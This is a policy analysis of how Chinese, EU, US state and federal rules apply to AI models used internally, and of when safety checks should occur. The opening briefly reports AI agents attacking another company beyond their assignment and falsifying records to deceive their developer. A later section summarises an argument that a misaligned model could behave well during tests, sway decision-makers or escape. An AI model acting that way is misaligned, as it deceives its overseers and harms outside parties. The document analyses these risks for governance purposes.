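These figures are approximate. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report mentions every important omission. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. METR also acknowledged that wanting companies to stay willing to invite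 investigators affected some of its editing decisions. The report is therefore more likely to understate the problem than exaggerate it.

The incident is weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary office work, because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack something and the impossible tasks left them no honest way to succeed. Still, they attacked another company without any outside customer asking them to, and a check at launch would not have prevented the in-house model's part in it.

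### Which duties applied in July 2026

The table shows the position of the in-house model, assuming that OpenAI had trained it with more than 10^26 operations.

| Rules | In force in July? | Duties for the in-house model |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Yes | None, because OpenAI did not offer it to the mainland public |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, but the Commission could not yet impose fines | Disputed; if they applied, probably an incident report within five days |
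| California's SB 53 | Yes | Internal-use rules in the safety framework, regular summaries to the state and possibly an incident report; no transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, from 1 January 2027 | None |
| US federal review | Agencies had not finished the framework | None |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If OpenAI had discovered the attack on 13 July, for example, its report would have been due by 28 July.

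The attack less clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident. Most kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Falsified records fit the deception requirement well. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI could not easily rely on that exclusion because ExploitGym tests hacking. It could more plausibly argue that small falsifications and an attempt to cheat on a test did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

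GPT-5.6 Sol was different because partners had used it since 26 June. If they were using it in their own businesses, the model's transparency report was due by that date, nearly two weeks before the agents began exchanging messages.

### China's exclusion

China's Interim Measures do not cover generative AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer could therefore let thousands of employees use a new model for a year without filing under these rules. General laws on cybersecurity and data would still apply to the developer's computers and the information on them, but they do not require the developer to test what the model can do.

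The exclusion fits the purpose of the Measures, which mostly concern what the public reads and sees. An internal coding agent creates little risk of spreading banned content, though it might be dangerous in other ways. When the company later files a public service based on the same model, the standard tests don't require it to report what the model did in-house or whether it helped to build other models.

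### Two readings of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unclear about whether it covers a model that only its developer uses. On a narrow reading, its duties for models apply only if the developer plans to place the model on the market. On a broad reading, a developer places a model on the market when its own staff in the EU start using it for work.

The narrow reading depends on a distinction between a *model* and a *system*, which is a model combined with the software and tools that let people use it. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that put AI systems "into service", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service.

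Pistillo argues for the broad reading. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union". A model needs an interface, tools and permissions to do useful work, so most models in internal use are part of a system. Under recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The exclusion in Article 2(8) no longer applies at that point, because it covers only the work done before the system goes into service.

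Kwon and Casper also think the recital would bring most operational internal models within the Act. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), a paper about academic AI research, also concludes from Commission guidance that "putting into service" includes systems an institution develops for in-house use.

This argument is weakest where it relies on recital 97, since a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo makes that point about another recital, on scientific research. A developer could make it about recital 97, because letting staff use a model is not what most people would call placing it on the market. Pistillo answers that the Act's definition is itself broad, since it includes supplying a model free of charge for use "in the course of a commercial activity". But he accepts that this interpretation would remove most of the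 difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

The broad reading also avoids the odd result of a company having duties for a specialised in-house tool but none for its most capable model. That could happen if the Act covered internal systems but left out general-purpose models and the systems built on them.

Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's chatbot is probably essential to providing it. A model that helps researchers explore designs for a successor that the company may never sell is a harder case. Large developers use the same model for both purposes, so they would struggle to rely on this exception for long.

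Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts this with product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which counts small experiments under controlled conditions as scientific research, but not work on products or large-scale production. By analogy, training a model to behave deceptively so that researchers can study deception would be scientific, while using a model to make the chips used for training more efficient would be product-oriented. The analogy has limits, since some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are large.

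The table compares the two readings for a company that has signed the EU Code.

| Use of a systemic-risk model | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| EU staff use it for two months before its EU launch | Notice and lighter tests during development; full assessment by launch | Full assessment and Model Report by the time staff start |
| EU staff use it to build products, but the company never releases it | Probably no duties for this model | Full assessment and Model Report by the time staff start |
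| Researchers build and use it only to study deception | None | None |
| Staff abroad use it, and none of its output reaches the EU | Probably none | Probably none |

Article 2 of the EU AI Act requires a link to the EU, which can exist because the developer supplies or uses a system there or because someone uses its output there. The Act might apply if a company ran an agent in California and sent the resulting research to engineers in Paris, but the company would probably have no duties for that agent if it kept both the agent and the research outside the EU.

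The broad reading is more convincing for models that do essential work on a product in the EU, because the European Commission's guidelines also treat some internal use as placing on the market. In practice, this reading would mainly make the full assessment due earlier. If staff in an EU office had used Mythos Preview for essential work from mid-March, Anthropic would have had to finish its assessment by then instead of in April.

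Even on the broad reading, the developer would largely decide when to assess the model again. Suppose staff fine-tune an internal agent every week, and its score on a hacking test rises by two points each time. If the company compares each version only with the previous week's and reassesses only when the score changes by at least five points, it would not reassess the agent even after 12 weeks, when the score has risen by 24 points. The company would notice the increase if it compared each version with the last one it had fully assessed.

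On the narrow reading, officials would learn much less about an internal model. Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed Model Report is due only when a developer places a model on the market. Until then, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents.

### California's confidential summaries

California addresses internal use directly. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company:

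- assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" in-house
- protects the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders

The company must then follow its framework, but the law sets no minimum number of tests and no level of risk at which staff must stop using a model. The law also doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how far they rely on its output. A regulator might well count six weeks of daily use by 2,000 engineers as extensive, even if the company calls it a trial.

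Large developers must also send the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. The office does not receive the underlying test results, and nobody independent checks the summary. The law requires the office to review incident reports, but not these summaries.

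A model's entire period of internal use can fall between two summaries. If a company reports every 91 days and uses a model in-house for six weeks before launch, the chance that a reporting date falls within those six weeks is 46% (42/91). This assumes the company does not time internal use around its reports. Otherwise, the first summary to cover the model would come after launch. If internal use lasts two months, the chance of a summary before launch rises to about two-thirds.

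An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publicly disclose their risk assessments for internal models. In 2025, legislators replaced that duty with the confidential summaries, one of a series of changes made to address opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from 11 September, lists the changes.

Some secrecy makes sense, because thieves could learn from a public report that a valuable new model exists, and competitors could learn what a company is working on. But the final law doesn't give the public even a redacted version of the summaries, and it exempts them from public records requests. Outside researchers therefore can't compare what a company tells the state about its internal models with what it later publishes at launch.

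Another of these changes limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. Under the final law, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Without such harm, the developer would have no duty to report the theft of even the most capable unreleased model as a critical safety incident. Under the EU Code, a signatory would have five days to report the same theft, if the Act covered the model.

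Employees can report some of what officials don't see. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an agent altering its records might not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the protection.

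### New York and Illinois

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will have nearly the same system of summaries. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's law also use the same undefined word, "extensively".

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
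| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Independent check | None | None | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's approval of the schedule should prevent a company from choosing a very long interval. In California, a company could use such an interval until somebody challenged it as unreasonable. New York's office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can sue. But New York covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a developer with no staff or computers there could keep an internal model outside the law.

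Large developers must also register with New York, so the state will know which companies to ask about internal models. But registration doesn't reveal which models a company has or how capable they are. In Illinois, an auditor could find that a company had left an assessment out of its summaries.

### Federal limits on staff access

The voluntary federal review affects internal use only briefly, because the reported limits on staff access apply during the 30-day window. Those limits, together with the logging and security requirements, could make theft or misuse less likely during that time, but staff may already have used the model freely for more than a month. If a company plans no release, no launch would trigger the review, and the limits would not apply.

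The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would cover some internal models more directly. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, even if they had released nothing. But the bill would ban deployment without compliance only when a model leaves the developer's custody. As Kwon and Casper point out, officials would also need to know which companies to ask. A developer could use a powerful model in-house for years without receiving a request, unless an employee told the government.

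## Should the check come before internal use, before launch or at release?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for earlier checks as models have improved. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that only required developers to publish. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests before launch, and in November he also wanted risk assessments before training and internal use. Other people support each of these timings, and some think a check at launch could make matters worse.

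### Publishing first and regulating later

Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information for later decisions. If every developer must describe its tests and report serious incidents, researchers can compare companies, and legislators can see which dangers are appearing and which tests detect them. Such rules were especially useful in 2025 because the science of testing AI models was immature and companies had not agreed on what to disclose.

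Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues more directly that strict rules would once have been premature. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or cause harm on its own. But nobody knew what form these risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers.

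He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This is a reason not to regulate too early, but it is also a problem for publication rules. If a company reports on launch day that its model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the amateur gets the model on the same day as the warning, which is too late when the harm can't be reversed.

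The California report partly anticipates this objection. It accepts that AI could cause irreversible harm, and it counts forecasts, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, so legislators do not have to wait for a disaster before acting. But if the law requires only reporting, nobody has to act on a forecast of harm.

Amodei thinks the evidence now exists, mainly because of what Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity. The evidence there is strong because testers can check whether an attack works. Other risks are harder to measure. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. A law could require models to pass tests for these risks, but nobody could yet say what should count as passing.

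Publication would still be useful under a stricter rule. Khan considers it the easiest part of a federal law to start quickly, because Congress could copy the contents of existing state and EU reports. She would add fixed contents, an unredacted copy for a regulator and someone to settle disputes over redactions.

### Testing before launch, as with medicines

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants the United States to vet frontier models before launch, as it does medicines, cars and nuclear technology. A model that failed could not be released. Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse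 a release that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

The comparison with medicines is partly sound. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, because patients can't check this themselves and the damage may be permanent. Customers can't easily judge a frontier model either, and the people it harms may not be customers, for example if someone uses it to attack a hospital's computers.

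But drug regulators have accepted ways to measure whether a treatment works, while AI testers have no equivalent for loss of control. Developers may also change a model every few weeks, while a pill stays the same after approval. And drug approval can be very slow. Amodei himself complains that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the US regulator approved only after years of use in Europe and Asia. Neither wants AI companies to wait that long, and some useful model tests take only days or weeks.

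Drug regulation also includes an earlier check. In the United States, a company normally has to submit its evidence and wait 30 days before first giving a new drug to human volunteers. This check is closer to one before internal use, because it comes when the product could first hurt someone.

A check before launch matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights, because it cannot withdraw them afterwards. Suppose one model in 50 has a flaw that would cause $5 billion in damage if the model stayed available, and a month of testing would find it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could withdraw it in time to prevent 80% of the damage, so testing before launch would save an average of $20 million per model. If the weights are published, testing first would save an average of $100 million. If the delay cost $50 million, testing would be worthwhile only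 for the model with published weights.

These numbers are invented, but they show why one waiting period may not suit every kind of release.

### Who would do the testing?

CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, has a budget of about $15 million. Sexton considers this too little for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million a year. The conservative America First Policy Institute has asked for the same amount, as did Representatives Obernolte and Trahan in their original draft of the Great American AI Act.

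At that level, according to Khan, CAISI would have more trouble matching AI companies' salaries and setting up computers for classified work than paying for chips, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training it. CAISI would also need rules on conflicts of interest, because many of the best candidates would come from the companies they would have to test.

In June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that tries to deal with limited capacity. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate their most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the launch. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could launch without penalty.

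The deadline would matter most when CAISI was busy. For example, CAISI might be able to test two models at a time, with each test taking 30 days and the deadline also set at 30 days. If three companies submitted models in the same week, one could launch after 30 days without a completed test. Under an approval rule, that company would have to wait about 60 days.

As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason to avoid a single government gatekeeper. But if CAISI warned of a catastrophe, publishing the warning would not stop the launch, and suing the company afterwards would not undo the harm.

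Under Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the government would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before launch whether the model was safe to release. The bill therefore provides for emergency intervention instead of a routine check, though the government could also use this power to stop a model in internal use.

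Private auditors could increase capacity, but the companies they audit would pay them, and the auditors would find it harder than the government to get classified information. Khan doubts that the country needs a new auditing industry for about five frontier developers. The government could test so few companies itself, though the work would grow if it also had to test every update and internal version.

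### Favouritism and foreign competition

Officials who can block a launch can also abuse that power. Sexton cites the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 as a warning, because it followed a complaint from another company instead of a systematic evaluation. He asks whether officials would have done the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. Officials did restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later that month, so the contrast is weaker than he suggests. But they sent OpenAI a request, whereas they gave Anthropic an order, so his worry about unequal treatment is reasonable.

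A law could reduce this problem by giving every developer the same test and a way to challenge the result. It could also separate the people who write the test from those who judge it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the current voluntary review because the director of the NSA does both. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors and that federal agencies make the final decision. This would make mistakes easier to catch, but a president could still pressure those agencies.

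Foreign competition is a better argument against a check before internal use than against one before launch. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Sixty days is a significant part of that lead, but during a launch delay of that length the developer can keep using the model and start building the next one, so it loses sales more than research time. The delay might even protect its lead, because competitors can't copy a model through distillation until they can use it.

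Sexton would apply the rule to any company that releases a frontier model in the United States, so foreign companies would not get a head start there. They could still win customers in other countries, and an American law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its model's weights at home.

### How a launch delay can widen the gap

The fact that research continues during a launch delay can also be a reason to oppose one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues as follows:

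1. A company's researchers can use a new model before the public does, including to build its successor.
2. Once models do most of the research, the goals of the model doing it will strongly influence the goals of the next one.
3. If the next model is powerful and has goals nobody intended, it will be hard to stop at launch. It could behave well during tests, influence the people making the decision or escape, and competition would encourage the company to release it.
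4. The most important time to check a model is therefore before it takes over the research.
5. A delay that applies only to the public launch lets the research continue, so the company's best model gets further ahead of the public's.
6. This gap makes it harder for outsiders to understand what is coming, study the best models or prepare for them. It also concentrates power in the company.

The post tentatively concludes that nobody should delay a public launch without also slowing development and internal use. It applies the same reasoning to a model that is loyal to a few people instead of having goals of its own.

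The first step is well supported. According to the post, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos in-house on 24 February 2026, 15 weeks before Fable 5 reached the public. The second step is more speculative, because no company has yet handed all its research to AI. In November Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without human help, though it might be able to soon.

The fifth step depends on the kind of delay. In the table, a company finishes a stronger model every 60 days. Normally its researchers start using each model immediately, and the public gets it 60 days later.

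| Rule | Researchers start using Model 1 | Public gets Model 1 | Newest model in research use that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra wait | Day 0 | Day 60 | Model 2 |
| 60 more days before launch | Day 0 | Day 120 | Model 3 |
| 60 days before research use | Day 60 | Day 60 | Model 1 |
| 60 days before research use and 60 more before launch | Day 60 | Day 120 | Model 2 |

If a company waits longer before launch, the public is two models behind it instead of one. Waiting before it uses the model for research closes the gap completely, as long as the company launches on time. The post similarly suggests that when a model can do nearly all AI research, the company should release it to the public before using it for that research.

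However, the gap widens only if the wait is added to the company's normal preparation time. If officials test the model during the 60 days before the planned launch, the public still gets it on the planned date. The argument is therefore strongest against long or unpredictable delays and weaker against a short review that starts early. It is weaker still against SB 53, which the post also lists as a possible cause of delay, because that law lets the developer choose its launch date.

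Misuse is the most obvious reason to delay a launch anyway. The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but argues that the effect over the following years is less clear, because regular releases help society learn about the risks and give more people tools to defend themselves. It argues that Mythos should have been released soon after training, on the grounds that the model was not capable of causing a global catastrophe. But a model can do enormous damage without causing a global catastrophe, and the banks and hospitals that run vulnerable software might reasonably have wanted more time.

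A limited release gives some of these organisations early access, but the post argues that it misses most of the benefits of a public launch, such as wider awareness of what AI can do. That is probably true for public debate, but much less so for fixing software, where a few dozen companies can protect many millions of users.

The post describes faster AI research as plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public access, because competitors can use a released model in their own research or copy its abilities. It also acknowledges that a delay at launch could be a step towards controls on internal use. A government that had built a competent agency to test models at launch could later ask the same people to assess models earlier.

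### Checks before training and internal use

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents could do together. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive people and act independently, so researchers have more to learn from them.

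Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns this into proposals for Congress. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would also test models, and independent evaluators would work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

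He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the wait considerably longer. The wait is meant to prevent a rapid cycle in which each model builds the next before anyone understands it.

This wait covers only one kind of internal use. On day 10, staff could still use the model for accounting or for testing its safety, but not for designing its successor. Someone would have to decide what counts as research. Amodei notes that companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and better filtering could also improve the next model. The evaluators inside the company could check the difficult cases if they could see enough of what staff and agents were doing.

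annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a broader rule. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights of a model. Staff can then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. If the company files a version on 1 June, staff can use it more widely from 11 June under the shorter wait, or from 30 August under the longer one. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when the new model could stop an older one that was already causing damage.

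The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang chose this partly because a ban on further training would discourage developers from submitting versions for testing. But a model that kept improving for 90 days might be quite different from the version the company had filed, so the newer version would need its own wait.

Neither proposal would necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Testing needs secure computers and good monitoring from the first day. A waiting period also does not protect a model's weights from theft.

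Delaying internal use may also delay the discovery of faults, since staff learn a lot by working with a model. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts this but would prefer the company to use the model first for less important work than AI research. That seems sensible, because a fault in an office assistant is easier to correct than one in the system that trains the next model.

### What did Anthropic delay?

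Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic in the November essay, and some news reports mixed them up.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and the security of the weights |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | The filters did not meet the company's standard |
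| Full internal use of one frontier model | During further testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days after training | An experiment with the proposed waiting period |

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrongly applied it to public release and staff use. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) has a headline that could also suggest a January launch, though the article correctly describes a delay to pretraining. Anthropic expects to start pretraining the model in January, so the launch will come later. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by then.

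Amodei says no safety incident caused the delay to pretraining. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. It has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to use its chips for post-training anyway. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators, including people from METR, now work inside Anthropic and could check what it did during the pause.

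### How much time would the waits buy?

Critics have tried to estimate how much a waiting period would slow AI development.

| Estimate | 14-day wait | Longer wait | What it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | About two weeks | About two months, for a 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research |
| Lifland | About four weeks | About 3.5 to five months, for a 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
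| Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait | Superintelligence |

The first two rows come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the third from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their similar results don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that his figures are very uncertain. They assume the wait applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

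Because a company has to wait again for each new model, the total delay can be longer than a single wait. But research continues during each wait because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the company can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. They conclude that the proposal would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. He never claimed that this measure alone would, but to gain that much time, a 60-day wait would clearly need to be longer or come with other limits.

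Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14-day version. If six more generations of models led to a loss of control, and research stopped completely during each wait, the waits would delay that loss by 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop building such systems even if its competitors continue. Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks AI can be built safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

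Lifland supports the longer waiting period but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, longer than the American lead over China allows. If he is right, a national waiting period could not provide enough time, no matter how well officials enforced it.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. But Anthropic meant to use the time to improve its security and alignment, so the delay could still be worthwhile if the weights are much harder to steal by January.

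Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The later delays, though small, count against that view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stronger laws and that companies should remain liable for harm, but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

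### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI has proposed a check that would depend on a model's capabilities, whether or not the company plans to use or release it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far AI exceeds human abilities. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on a limit and need adequate safeguards before exceeding it.

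A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring the limits by *perplexity*, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and n is the number of words. If a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity. An agreed limit would therefore be a minimum perplexity, which no company could go below until it had the necessary safeguards.

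Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so a perplexity limit could apply before anyone used the model for other work. All companies would have to test on the same text and make sure their models had not been trained on it. But perplexity does not show what a model can do with tools, or how much post-training has improved it. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network, so companies would still need to test for specific dangers.

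The proposal goes much further than OpenAI's June blueprint, which would let a developer launch a model despite a bad evaluation. But the limits would depend on competitors accepting them, and a company that refused could gain an advantage. Amodei warned in September that some agreements between AI companies to slow progress would be legally difficult without government support.
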